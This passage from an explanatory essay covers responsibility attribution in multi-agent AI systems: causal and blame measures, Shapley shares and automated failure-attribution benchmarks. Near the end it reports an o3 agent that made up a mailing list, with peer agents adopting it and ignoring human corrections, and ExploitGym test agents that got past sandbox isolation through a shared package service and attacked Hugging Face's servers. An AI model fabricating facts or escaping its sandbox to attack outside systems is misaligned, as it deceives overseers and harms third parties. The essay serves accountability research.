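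Among the peers, the inevitability test identifies whoever accepted second as the one to blame, because two acceptances guarantee the order. Suppose that was B. Repairing B alone would not have prevented the shortage, since A and C would still have accepted. The test selects B only because it counts C's refusal as feasible, although C would never have refused. If "feasible" covered only what the reviewers would really have done, failure would have been inevitable before anyone voted.

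There may not have been a second acceptance, since B and C accepted concurrently in the earlier example with vector clocks. Chen and colleagues' definition assumes that one agent acts at a time, so an investigator applying it would have to choose between B and C by whose message happened to arrive first.

**The degree of responsibility** replaces a yes-or-no answer with a number. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, count an action as a cause if the outcome would depend on it under some contingency, which can mean that other people or agents had acted differently. Its degree of responsibility is

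1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the action critical. An action that is not a cause has a degree of 0. In an election won 6–5, every winning vote is already critical and has a degree of 1. In one won 11–0, five other votes must change before any vote is critical, so each has a degree of 1/6.

In the orchestrated version, both omissions are already critical, so each agent has a degree of responsibility of 1. Among the peers, one other reviewer must refuse before a given acceptance becomes critical, so each reviewer has a degree of 1/2. This fits Thompson's view that an official can't escape responsibility by saying that someone else would have done the same. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, compares the underlying definition of cause with the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element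 of a sufficient set of conditions. Any two acceptances are sufficient for the order, and each is necessary within its pair, so all three reviewers count as causes under that test too.

People seem to judge in a similar way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research, describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which group members counted triangles. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted participants' assignments of responsibility better than a simple counterfactual test or the size of each person's counting error did. The patients might therefore hold each reviewer partly responsible even though none is a but-for cause.

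### How the model of events affects the answer

The degree of responsibility can depend on how an investigator models a case. In Chockler and Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and either throw would have broken it, but Suzy's rock gets there first. If the model records only who threw, each throw is a cause with a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If it also records whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's throw is not a cause.

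Giving each reviewer a degree of 1/2 assumes that the system waits for all three answers before ordering. If it placed the order as soon as the second acceptance arrived, the third came too late to matter and has a degree of 0. The first two each have a degree of 1 if the investigator allows a contingency in which two acceptances fail to trigger an order, and 1/2 if not. The investigator therefore needs to know exactly when the system acted, so detailed records are worth keeping even when they don't identify a culprit.

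Chockler and Halpern also separate responsibility from blame, which depends on what someone knew beforehand. In their example of a ten-person firing squad, only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. Each has a degree of blame of 1/10, because blame is the expected degree of responsibility, given what each marksman knew before firing.

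Suppose the company supplying reviewer A thought there was a one-in-ten chance that the stock figure was out of date. It also thought that each of the other reviewers had an even chance of accepting, independently of the other. A's acceptance would be critical if exactly one of them accepted, and would have a degree of 1/2 if both did. The degree of blame is therefore

1/10 × (1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2) = 1/16.

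A lawyer could object that the company should have known the record was unreliable. Chockler and Halpern allow for this by replacing what someone knew with what they should have known, which could raise the figure considerably. They do not claim to measure moral responsibility, which also depends on intentions and the available alternatives.

### Dividing the shortage into shares

The degrees of responsibility add up to 2 in the orchestrated version and 1.5 among the peers, so a court could not use them directly as shares of the cost of 360 missing doses. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides a total into a share for each contributor. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) uses it to divide the loss when a team of agents performs worse than it could have.

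Let v(S) be the loss the team would have avoided if the agents in group S had acted as well as possible while the others behaved as they did. With n agents, agent i's share is

β_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S runs over every group that does not include i. This is the same as correcting the agents one at a time in a random order and charging each, on average, with the additional loss that its correction avoids.

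In the orchestrated version, correcting whichever agent comes first in the random sequence prevents the whole shortage, so each agent's share is 1/2, or 180 doses. Among the peers, the first correction changes nothing and the second blocks the order. Each reviewer comes second in a third of the possible sequences, so each reviewer's share is 1/3, or 120 doses.

Triantafyllou and colleagues restate the known result that the Shapley value is the only method with three properties. The shares add up to the whole loss, agents that contribute equally receive equal shares, and each share depends only on what correcting the agent would add and never falls as that contribution rises. A related method, the Banzhaf index, gives every group S the same weight and can assign too much blame. It would blame each peer for 180 doses, a total of 540 for a shortage of 360. Blaming each agent for what it could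 have avoided alone fails in both versions, because it would blame the stock agent and the orchestrator for all 360 doses each and the peers for none.

The Shapley value also has a flaw, which Triantafyllou and colleagues demonstrate: an agent can receive more blame after changing its behaviour in a way that improves the team's result, even if the other agents behave as before. A supplier that expected to pay according to these shares might therefore have a reason not to improve its agent. The researchers' alternative avoids this problem but leaves some of the loss unassigned.

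They also propose that an agent should not receive more blame merely because the investigator does not fully know how the agents behave. They call this rule Blackstone consistency, after the maxim that it is better for ten guilty persons to escape than for one innocent to suffer. If the stock agent's trace is missing, for instance, its supplier should not pay more than it would have with a complete record.

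### What happens when all three must agree

The two versions of the hospital order case differ in their architecture and in how many failures it took for the wrong order to go out. In the orchestrated version, both safeguards had to fail. Among the peers, two failures out of three were enough, so one failure was always unnecessary. Requiring all three peers to accept the order, while keeping them equals, would separate the effect of the architecture from that of the voting rule.

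| Test | Orchestrated | Peers, two of three must accept | Peers, all three must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for cause | Both agents | Nobody | All three |
| Decisive error | Stock agent | None | First to accept |
| Failure inevitable | Orchestrator | Second to accept | Third to accept |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 each | 1/2 each | 1 each |
| Shapley share | 1/2 each | 1/3 each | 1/3 each |

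Under the new voting rule, any one refusal would have blocked the order, so every reviewer is a but-for cause, and the first acceptance becomes a decisive error. The group still has no orchestrator, so the earlier voting rule, rather than the lack of a central agent, was the reason there was no single agent to blame.

Similarly, if an orchestrator asked three workers to review the order and followed the majority, none of the workers would be a but-for cause of a mistake they all made. The orchestrator would be a but-for cause if it had a duty to check the date, because every order passes through it. Peers could create an equivalent checkpoint by requiring one of them to check the date before any order goes out.

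Chockler and Halpern point out that a system tolerates faults better when no component has a high degree of responsibility for the outcome. One faulty reviewer can hold up a sound order if approval must be unanimous, but not under the two-of-three rule. A hospital that switched to unanimity to make blame easier to assign might find its medicines arriving late more often.

Requiring unanimity makes all three reviewers but-for causes, so there is still no single agent to blame. The decisive-error and inevitability tests distinguish between them only by the order in which they voted. An engineer need not follow that order, since repairing any one reviewer's date check would have prevented this shortage. Under the two-of-three rule, the engineer would have to repair two reviewers, change the rule or make sure that the stock figure has a date.

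### Agents that respond to one another

The calculations for the peers also depend on the reviewers not being influenced by each other's votes. If B and C would have followed A's lead, a refusal by A would have led to three refusals, and A would be a but-for cause even under the two-of-three rule. An investigator therefore needs to know what each agent had seen when it acted and how it would have responded if it had seen something else.

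*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) extends the tests to agents that act over time with partial information. In its model, each agent receives its own observations, which update its "information state", a summary of the information it uses to choose actions. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in that state, and the agents' combined actions affect what happens next.

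Probabilities alone cannot show what would have happened in one particular run. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore rewrite the model as a set of equations in which separate noise variables represent chance. For example, agent i's action at time t is

A_{i,t} = g(I_{i,t}, U_{i,t}),

where I is its information state and U is the chance element. The investigator changes one action, keeps every U as it was and recalculates the rest of the run. A later agent can then respond to the change, but it doesn't act differently merely because of a new roll of the dice.

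Existing tests can go wrong when agents respond to each other. Triantafyllou and colleagues discuss a known example in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. Standard definitions by Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl make the antidote a cause of the victim's survival, because the victim would have died from the poison without it, even though the assassin would not have added the poison without the antidote. Ruling out abnormal situations resolves this example, but Triantafyllou and colleagues construct others where it does not help. Their own definition uses the information states to account for how one agent's action depends on another's.

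The methods in the 2022 paper also change how actions add up to an agent's responsibility. Suppose the stock agent sent two undated messages, and the orchestrator would have noticed the problem only if both had included the date. Each omission would then have k = 1 and a degree of 1/2, so the stock agent would seem less responsible for failing twice than for failing once. The methods prevent an agent from reducing its responsibility in this way, and they also consider how many of the causes the agent took part in.

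These corrections made a substantial difference in simulations of Goofspiel, a card game. In one configuration with 12 actions in total, the but-for test failed to account properly for the conditions under which agents chose at least three of the actions in most games. A Halpern–Pearl definition had the same problem with at least two. The corrections changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by up to 50 to 112 per cent in total, depending on the method.

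These tests would be much harder to apply to language-model agents. Even in the simpler setting, different equations can fit the same probabilities but imply different answers about what would have happened. Investigators rarely have equations for a language model's choices, and replaying a step shows only how the model tends to act on average, while the tests require knowing what would have happened in the particular run under investigation.

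Exact degrees of responsibility can also be hard to calculate. A small vote is easy to work out by hand, but Chockler and Halpern prove that the problem is computationally hard in general. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) looks for causes with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising possibilities instead of trying them all, and then assigns responsibility.

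### When experts choose different steps

Experts reading logs rarely calculate any of these measures, and they often disagree. In Chen and colleagues' study, the experts' first labels had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In both this study and Zhang and colleagues' study, the experts then discussed uncertain cases until they agreed on one answer.

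Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that attributing a failure to a single cause discards useful information, because a failure can have several valid explanations. They collected 289 logs from Magentic-One and from CaptainAgent, which assembles a team of agents for each task. Three experts independently read every log and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. For each step, they explained what was wrong and what the agent should have done.

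All three experts marked only 16.2 per cent of the steps that at least one of them marked. Two experts marked 27.8 per cent, and a single expert marked the remaining 56.1 per cent. In one of the paper's examples, analysts blame different steps because they have different ideas of a good plan. One expects the agents to search the web first, while another accepts an attempt to solve the problem with code.

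These figures do not show that every answer was valid. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so a stricter expert would have marked many steps that nobody else did. Some of those marks were probably mistakes that a discussion would have cleared up. But careful readers can still disagree. In the hospital's log, one expert could reasonably blame the stock agent for leaving out the date, and another could reasonably blame the orchestrator for not checking it.

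In and colleagues rank the steps by how many experts marked them and test whether an automated method produces a similar ranking. They run each language model several times, combine its answers in the same way, and compare the rankings using normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which is higher when important steps are near the top. In its linear form, a step marked by r experts and ranked in position j adds r/log₂(j + 1) to the total, which is then divided by the score of a perfect ranking.

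Suppose all three experts marked line 4 of the hospital's log, two marked line 5 and one marked line 6. A method that ranked line 5 first, line 4 second and line 6 third would score about 0.92 out of 1. If it listed only lines 5 and 6, it would score about 0.55. In and colleagues also have a language model rate the explanations from 1 to 10, partly by how well they match the experts' reasoning and the events in the log.

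The ranking gives an engineer a sensible order for investigating possible repairs. It would help less with the three peers if every expert marked all three acceptances, because the acceptances would tie for first place. A lawyer could not use the ranking to divide responsibility, because it counts how many experts chose a step, not how much the step contributed to the harm.

Earlier studies reported low scores for automated methods, which In and colleagues attribute largely to benchmarks that accept only one answer. Their explanation is plausible where several answers are reasonable, but their scoring also gives partial credit for an imperfect ranking. A higher score on their benchmark therefore does not show that a method is better at finding the one agent an engineer needs to repair, if there is one.

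## How accurately the faulty agent can be found, and whether structure matters

If experts disagree about which step to blame, no automated method can match all of them. Experiments have measured how often a language model names the agent and step that experts settled on, but have done little to test whether it does so more often when an orchestrator runs the system.

### The first scores

Who&When, the benchmark from Zhang and colleagues, contains 184 failure logs from 127 systems. Magentic-One produced 58 of the logs, and 126 teams assembled by CaptainAgent produced one each.

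The three experts divided the logs equally, settled the doubtful cases together, and then each reviewed a colleague's labels. Labels that an expert felt sure of therefore rest mainly on that expert's judgment and one colleague's review.

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of having a model find the same answers:

- **Whole log at once:** the model reads everything, then names an agent and a step.
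- **Step by step:** the model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with that half until one step is left.

GPT-4o found the faulty agent most often when it read the whole log, with a score of 53.5 per cent. But this method found the right step only 8.7 per cent of the time, which is worse than the 11.6 per cent expected from guessing. Reading step by step gave the best score for steps, 14.2 per cent. All these figures are averages over both kinds of log, and GPT-4o's scores also average runs with and without the correct answer to the original task.

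Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model needs the whole conversation to judge the agents' roles but loses track of individual steps in a long text. A model that reads step by step can follow each step but may judge the roles without enough context. In the hospital's log, it might stop at line 4, where the stock agent leaves out the date, and never read line 5, where the orchestrator skips its check. The decisive-error test also attributes the failure to the stock agent, so the model's answer would be marked correct even though it had missed half of the evidence.

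Errors are much harder to locate in long logs. The Magentic-One logs run from 5 to 130 steps, and accuracy in identifying the faulty step fell to almost zero on the longest. Getting close to that step is easier than identifying it exactly. The whole-log method came within five steps of it 43.1 per cent of the time on the Magentic-One logs.

The methods were more useful for finding patterns across many failures than for diagnosing a single one. All three correctly identified Magentic-One's browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often. That result could help an engineer decide which agent to improve, but it would not help a lawyer establish which agent caused a particular shortage.

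### Later results on the same logs

Banerjee, Nair and Borogovac (2025), in *Where Did It All Go Wrong?*, tried to cover the whole log without overloading the model. Their method, ECHO, keeps the steps next to the one under examination in full, reduces those two or three steps away to their key reasoning, summarises those four to six away, and keeps only milestones from the rest. Three copies of one model then analyse the result independently, each with different instructions, such as to demand strong evidence or to look for errors that several agents share. ECHO weights their votes by their stated confidence.

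ECHO found the right agent 67 to 69 per cent of the time and the right step 27 to 29 per cent of the time. It did almost as well without the correct answer to the task, which an investigator often won't have. Some of the improvement may come from the model, because ECHO ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of GPT-4o. Banerjee and colleagues assume that errors mostly add up rather than emerge from interaction, so ECHO's scores are weak evidence of how well it handles diffuse causation.

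*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on finding the faulty step. One model lists everything that looks wrong in a log and draws a graph of which steps depend on which, linking two steps only if it judges the earlier one both necessary and sufficient for the later one. It then picks a suspect step from the graph, and a second model examines the steps connected to it.

To examine step i, the second model imagines a log in which every step up to i is correct and the rest are unchanged. It predicts the final answer, and the software calculates S_i, the similarity in meaning between that prediction and the correct answer. The value of correcting step i is

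ΔS_i = S_i − S_{i−1}.

Nothing actually reruns, so the result depends on how well the model can guess what would have happened.

In one example, a system had to find the missing character in a short program. The browsing agent returned an incomplete description of the programming language at step 8, the orchestrator passed it on unchecked at step 9, and another worker made up an answer from it at step 12. Steps 8 and 9 resemble the hospital order case, in which a worker leaves something out and the orchestrator doesn't notice. But DCFA attributed the failure to the worker at step 12, because correcting that step improved the predicted answer the most.

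The table compares scores when the model is given the correct answer to the task. The CaptainAgent logs average about 9 steps and the Magentic-One logs about 52.

| Method | Model | Agent, CaptainAgent logs | Agent, Magentic-One logs | Step, CaptainAgent logs | Step, Magentic-One logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | None | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | GPT-4o | 54.3% | 55.2% | 12.5% | 5.3% |
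| Step by step | GPT-4o | 35.2% | 34.5% | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| Binary search | GPT-4o | 44.1% | 51.7% | 24.0% | 6.9% |
| ECHO | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.8% | 68.4% | 28.8% | 28.1% |
| DCFA | Best of six models | – | – | 53.2% | 24.1% |

Wang and colleagues judge methods by how accurately they identify the faulty step, because they consider accuracy scores for identifying the faulty agent inflated. Identifying the right step also identifies the right agent, so DCFA's accuracy in identifying the agent must be at least 53.2 per cent on the short logs.

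DCFA clearly outperforms ECHO on short logs. On long logs, its best score is below the one Banerjee and colleagues report for ECHO. However, Wang and colleagues, who had no official code and rebuilt ECHO from its description, got only 20.7 per cent with their version on those logs. It is therefore unclear which method is better on long logs. These logs come from Magentic-One, the system whose ledgers are the best argument for a central decision log.

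Newer models explain only part of the progress. When GPT-4o read logs step by step with the correct answer available, it found the right step 16.3 per cent of the time, with both kinds of log weighted equally. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the same method averaged 20.6 per cent across six newer models, while DCFA averaged 32.7 per cent. The six include GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are no longer the strongest models, so scores may have risen since.

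DCFA takes about five minutes per log, while the original labels took roughly 27 minutes of expert time per log. It could give an expert a starting point, but on the long logs that starting point would usually be wrong.

### What fuller traces add

Who&When's logs omit the agents' inputs. Chen and colleagues measured how much such gaps matter by hiding parts of the full execution traces in their own benchmark. In the version shown here, a model could search the traces and look up details as needed.

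| What the model could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the task and system | 57% | 23% |
| No agent inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Chen and colleagues report a 76 per cent improvement in identifying the step, which is relative to the lowest score and equals a rise of 13 percentage points. The scores are not directly comparable with those for Who&When, because the experts labelled the step at which failure became inevitable instead of the decisive error. The rows within the table can be compared because they all cover the same failures.

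Letting the model rerun steps raised its score for identifying the faulty step to 33 per cent but barely changed its score for identifying the faulty agent. Withholding the correct answer to the task lowered the scores it achieved with the full trace to 59 per cent for the agent and 26 per cent for the step.

These results qualify Reid and colleagues' view that attribution is tractable where one organisation governs every agent and keeps adequate logs. Even with full traces, the model identified the wrong agent in about a third of cases. People may do better, but they are slow, and an organisation with thousands of runs a day cannot have experts review every failure.

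In Magentic-One, the model found the right step in 52 per cent of failures that began in the last third of a run, but in only 8 per cent of those that began in the first. Chen and colleagues link the early failures to the orchestrator's initial planning and choice of workers. A bad plan may look reasonable until a later step fails. These failures are hard to find even though the orchestrator writes its plan down.

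### No peers in the logs

These scores don't show whether an orchestrator makes the faulty agent easier to find, because neither benchmark includes a peer-to-peer system. Magentic-One has an orchestrator, and Chen and colleagues describe CaptainAgent as having a controller that assembles and coordinates each team. Their benchmark adds SWE-agent, a single agent for software work whose internal parts they treat as separate components.

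Comparing the systems in these benchmarks does not isolate the effect of structure, because the systems also differ in their tasks, the length of their logs and the number of agents that could be at fault. With full traces, the model found the right component in 67 per cent of failures for both CaptainAgent and Magentic-One and in 64 per cent for SWE-agent. In Who&When, guessing finds the right agent more than twice as often in CaptainAgent's logs as in Magentic-One's, because fewer agents could be at fault. A peer system with three agents would likewise look easier to diagnose than an orchestrated one with eight.

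### Structure and the type of failure

Chen and colleagues' scores fell when the model had no description of the system, which suggests that knowing how agents are organised helps. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined this directly in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, which distinguishes four structures. In a layered system, work passes along a chain. A centralised system has a hub, as an orchestrated system does, and a decentralised system consists of peers. In a shared message pool, agents post to and read from a common board.

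They used 851 traces that already had labels for 14 types of failure, such as ignoring another agent's input or not verifying a result. To test whether the types depend on the structure, they calculated

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E,

where O is the number of times a type of failure occurred in a structure and E is the number expected if structure made no difference. The result was 409.9, with a probability of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷⁰ of arising by chance. That probability is not exact, because the test assumes independent observations and one trace can contain several failures, but the association is strong.

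| Structure | Traces among the 851 | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Layered | 256, from ChatDev | Agents withhold or ignore information, so early facts don't reach later stages |
| Centralised | 165, from Magentic-One | The hub's checks no longer match what the workers are doing |
| Shared message pool | 430, from MetaGPT | Later readers reinterpret earlier messages |
| Decentralised | None | In other traces, peers wait for each other or confuse their roles |

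The 851 traces include only one system for each structure, so the association could be due to ChatDev's prompts or MetaGPT's tasks instead of how their agents communicate. Liu and colleagues also collected traces from other systems, including decentralised ones, and found broadly consistent patterns. But they planted faults in those traces, so how often each failure occurred depends partly on which faults they chose.

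They then gave this information to models that diagnose failures and measured accuracy with Macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for each type of failure so that rare types count as much as common ones. The score of a smaller model, gpt-mini, rose from 0.173 to 0.350. The score of the larger GPT-5.4 rose only from 0.372 to 0.399, possibly because it could already work out the structure from the trace.

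Liu and colleagues gave the smaller model the name of the structure, the frequency of each type of failure in that structure across 400 earlier traces, and a description of the typical failures. Because each structure corresponds to one system, this may have helped mainly by telling the model how ChatDev or MetaGPT usually fails. On the 961 traces from one of the other sets, more than half of them decentralised, the smaller model improved only from 0.304 to 0.321 and the larger one from 0.320 to 0.356.

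The method also identifies the type of failure, not the agent responsible. In the orchestrated version of the hospital order case, it might show that an agent withheld information and that verification failed, but the investigator would still have to find out which agents were involved. It could be misleading in the peer-to-peer version, where the three reviewers failed to verify a figure. That failure is typical of a hub, so a model that associates peer-to-peer systems with agents waiting for each other or confusing their roles might miss it.

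### Containing an error and tracing it

An orchestrator may prevent some errors from causing harm, which is a different advantage from making them easier to trace. The most careful comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which tested nine models on up to six benchmarks, with the same prompts, tools and computing budget for each arrangement of agents. In its "independent" system, agents never communicate, and an aggregator joins their answers without checking them. In the peer-to-peer system, agents debate in rounds. The hybrid system has an orchestrator but also allows some direct communication between workers.

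They use two measures of error growth that are easy to confuse. Task-level amplification is the share of tasks that a group of agents fails divided by the share that a single agent fails. Trace-level amplification uses the text that the agents generate to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause.

| Arrangement | Trace-level amplification | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% |
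| Orchestrator and workers | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% |
| Peers | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% |

The orchestrator contained errors better than the peers did by the trace-level measure, but the peers completed slightly more tasks. Kim and colleagues put task-level amplification at about 1.1 to 1.3, although their average completion rates imply a figure close to 1 for both the orchestrated and the peer systems. Once they accounted for other features of coordination, trace-level amplification had no significant effect of its own on performance. These averages therefore offer little support for choosing an orchestrator to reduce the number of failures.

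The researchers also counted context omissions, in which an agent fails to use information established earlier. The rate was 8.3 per cent with an orchestrator, 11.2 per cent among peers that debate and 24.1 per cent among independent agents, which don't communicate. The peers' rate was much closer to the orchestrated system's than to the independent agents'. The hospital's three reviewers, who accept an order without questioning the figure or each other, are more like the independent agents. Most of the benefit seems to come from having someone check, whether that is an orchestrator or a peer.

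In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that a hub can also spread an error. They introduced one false claim into a group and tracked how many agents stated it or relied on it. By the end, the claim had reached 100 per cent of the agents in a centralised system and 98 per cent in a decentralised one, where it spread more slowly.

Their model of this process gives each agent i a probability s_i(t) of having adopted the claim by round t:

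s_i(t + 1) = (1 − δ)s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t))f_i(t).

Here δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim, and f_i is the chance that at least one of the agents it hears from persuades it:

f_i(t) = 1 − Π_j (1 − βs_j(t)).

The product covers every agent j whose messages reach i, and β is the chance that an agent holding the claim passes it on in one round. The best-fitting β was 0.67 for the centralised system and 0.37 for the decentralised one.

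Suppose reviewer A believes the figure of 400 and reviewer B has no view. With the decentralised value, B has a 37 per cent chance of adopting the figure in the next round. If reviewer C also believes it, the chance rises to 1 − 0.63², or about 60 per cent. A worker that hears the figure only from an orchestrator has a 67 per cent chance of adopting it. The best-fitting value of δ was 0 for the centralised system and 0.025 for the decentralised one, so agents in either structure rarely dropped the claim after adopting it.

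These findings are compatible with those of Kim and colleagues. An orchestrator that checks results can stop a worker's error, but if it accepts the error, it passes the error on to every agent that depends on its instructions. Xie and colleagues measured how far a claim spread, while Kim and colleagues measured extra work and completed tasks. Neither group had an investigator try to find the agent where an error began.

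An orchestrator that catches more errors could make the remaining ones harder to trace. If it catches nine of a worker's ten mistakes, the tenth is likely to be the one that looked most plausible, and an investigator must then decide whether to blame the worker that made it or the orchestrator that missed it. An unchecked error may be easier to trace if each agent copies it word for word. But agents often rephrase what they pass on, and Xie and colleagues point out that this makes an error hard to trace back from the final result.

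### The missing experiment

Researchers could test directly whether structure matters by giving the same agents the same tasks, planting the same faults, and changing only whether an orchestrator or the agents themselves coordinate the work. Investigators who did not know where the faults were would then try to find them. Because the researchers planted each fault, they would know which agent and step were responsible without relying on experts to agree.

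Liu and colleagues built most of what is needed to test whether structure affects how accurately the faulty agent can be found. They produced 408 traces in a single codebase, 102 for each of four structures, with the same agent names and log format. They varied the connections between agents and how the agents took turns, and planted faults in most of the runs. But they used the traces to test whether a model could recognise the structure, not whether it could find the faulty agent. The model recognised 89 per cent of the centralised systems and 73 per cent of the decentralised ones. This suggests that it is harder to work out from a trace who coordinated with whom among peers, which might make the faulty agent harder to find as well.

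The experiment would need to separate the effect of the structure from that of the records. Investigators could work from the orchestrator's decision log in some trials, from the peers' messages in others, and from full execution traces of both systems in the rest. If they found the faulty agent more accurately with the decision log than with the peers' messages, but equally accurately in both systems with full traces, the orchestrator's advantage would come from what it records. An operator could then get the same benefit by recording more about the peers.

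The researchers would also have to allow for errors that an orchestrator catches. If they examined only failed runs, the faults left in the orchestrated system might be the most deceptive ones, which would make the system look harder to diagnose than it is. They could report how many faults each structure kept from causing a failure, then compare accuracy on the faults that caused a failure in both. Agents also make mistakes of their own, so rerunning each failure without the planted fault would show whether that fault was likely to have caused it.

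Reliably determining whether structure matters would take more traces per structure than Liu and colleagues had. If investigators found the right agent 66 per cent of the time in one structure and 56 per cent in the other, a study would need about 370 failed runs per structure, by a standard calculation, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Using the same tasks and faults in both structures could reduce that number.

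Some of the faults should resemble the peer-to-peer version of the hospital order case, in which correcting one agent changes nothing. If every answer in a benchmark is a single agent, an investigator who correctly reports that no single agent was decisive will be marked wrong. Such cases should appear under both structures, with an orchestrator that follows a majority vote in one and peers that vote among themselves in the other. This would show whether investigators can recognise these cases or just blame whichever agent stands out in the record.

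## Two real failures among agents without a designated coordinator

Until someone runs that experiment, the best evidence about agents without a coordinator comes from two real failures with good records. In one, four agents spent days looking for a contact list that did not exist. In the other, hundreds of agents attacked a company's servers.

### A contact list that never existed

AI Digest runs AI Village, a public project in which language models pursue open-ended goals. Each agent has its own computer, and all of them talk in a shared group chat. In May and June 2025, four agents were trying to write a story and gather 100 people to celebrate it.

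According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, OpenAI's o3 made up a 93-person mailing list and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and created an empty one named "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93" after the story. Both agents, along with Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then searched for the list for four days, although several people repeatedly told them it had never existed.

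An investigator could blame o3 for inventing the list, Sonnet for making it look real, or all four agents for relying on it. In its review of 2025, AI Village writes in one place that o3 derailed the project and in another that "sycophantic agreement" spread the false belief to every agent.

The invention was a but-for cause and the earliest mistake, so o3 is responsible under the decisive-error test. Sonnet's part is less certain. The search followed the creation of the empty file, but the other agents might have believed o3 even without that file.

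Unlike the hospital's shortage, this loss also grew with every hour of searching. The agents ran for two hours a day, so each spent about eight hours on the search. Once people had corrected them, any agent could have stopped wasting its own time, regardless of what o3 had done. The agents had some excuse for ignoring the corrections, because other users of the same chat were asking them for emails about budgies and urging them to look at pictures of cats, which made a stranger's comment weak evidence.

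A record of each file's origin would have listed its creator, the request that prompted it and the source of its contents. For this file, the record would have shown that Sonnet created it after a message from o3, and that it was empty and had no source. That would have established what Sonnet did, but it might not have ended the search, because the agents could still have thought the real list was somewhere else.

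The agents' memories needed the same kind of record. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* includes an organiser's message about a similar false belief, that responses to a sign-up form had been lost. He thought that one agent had hallucinated the responses and the rest had recorded them as fact. If each memory had cited its source, every agent's belief in the mailing list would have been traceable to o3's message, which had no source, and the four agents' agreement would have counted as one unsupported claim.

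Software, rather than the agents, would have to produce such a record. The same page describes o3 reporting hashes for files that did not exist. Hashes are the fingerprints that tamper-evident logs rely on. A language model summarised the page, which may contain errors.

Outsiders can check much of this because AI Village publishes the agents' chat, reasoning and memories. Simon Willison found that the site loaded what looked like full transcripts when he traced a different incident there.

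The organisers removed o3 after it had repeatedly spread false information for months. They based the decision on this pattern of behaviour, which is easier to establish than the cause of a single failure. But they ran only one copy of each model, with one accumulated memory, and they warn that they therefore cannot separate a model's own tendencies from the effects of its memory. Someone who wanted to repair o3 instead of removing it would not know whether to change the model or clear its memory.

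### Which company was responsible

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well an agent can exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the agents in separate sandboxes to isolate them from each other and from the internet. But the agents shared an internal service for software packages, and some of them worked out how to leave messages for each other there, creating a peer-to-peer system that nobody had designed.

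When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, nobody had publicly connected it to OpenAI. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. According to OpenAI's technical report, an alert on 19 July led its staff to suspicious activity by agents in its research environment. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account.

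Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the attack. It had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI publicly disclosed its agents' involvement on 21 July.

The two companies made the connection by comparing records. They would have needed to do this even with signed logs, because Hugging Face had never agreed to exchange messages with OpenAI's agents and so had no acknowledgements from them.

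The companies knew whose agents were responsible weeks before anyone could say with confidence which agents had done what, whereas in the hospital case, investigators might identify the faulty agent before its principal.

### Which agents did what

Most of what the public knows about individual agents comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

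They concluded that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the attackers ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells.

The investigators' evidence improved with each visit. At first, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they could not tell from this sample how many agents used the board without joining the attack. For the last visit, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board. The investigators already had some of these, so the total came to about 1,300. The transcripts included the agents' written reasoning.

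The agents chose their own names on the board, and the investigators were at first unsure whether each name belonged to a single agent. With the larger set, they could trace almost any message to its author. From a random sample of 100 messages, they estimated that the agents in their set had written well over 95 per cent of the messages on the board.

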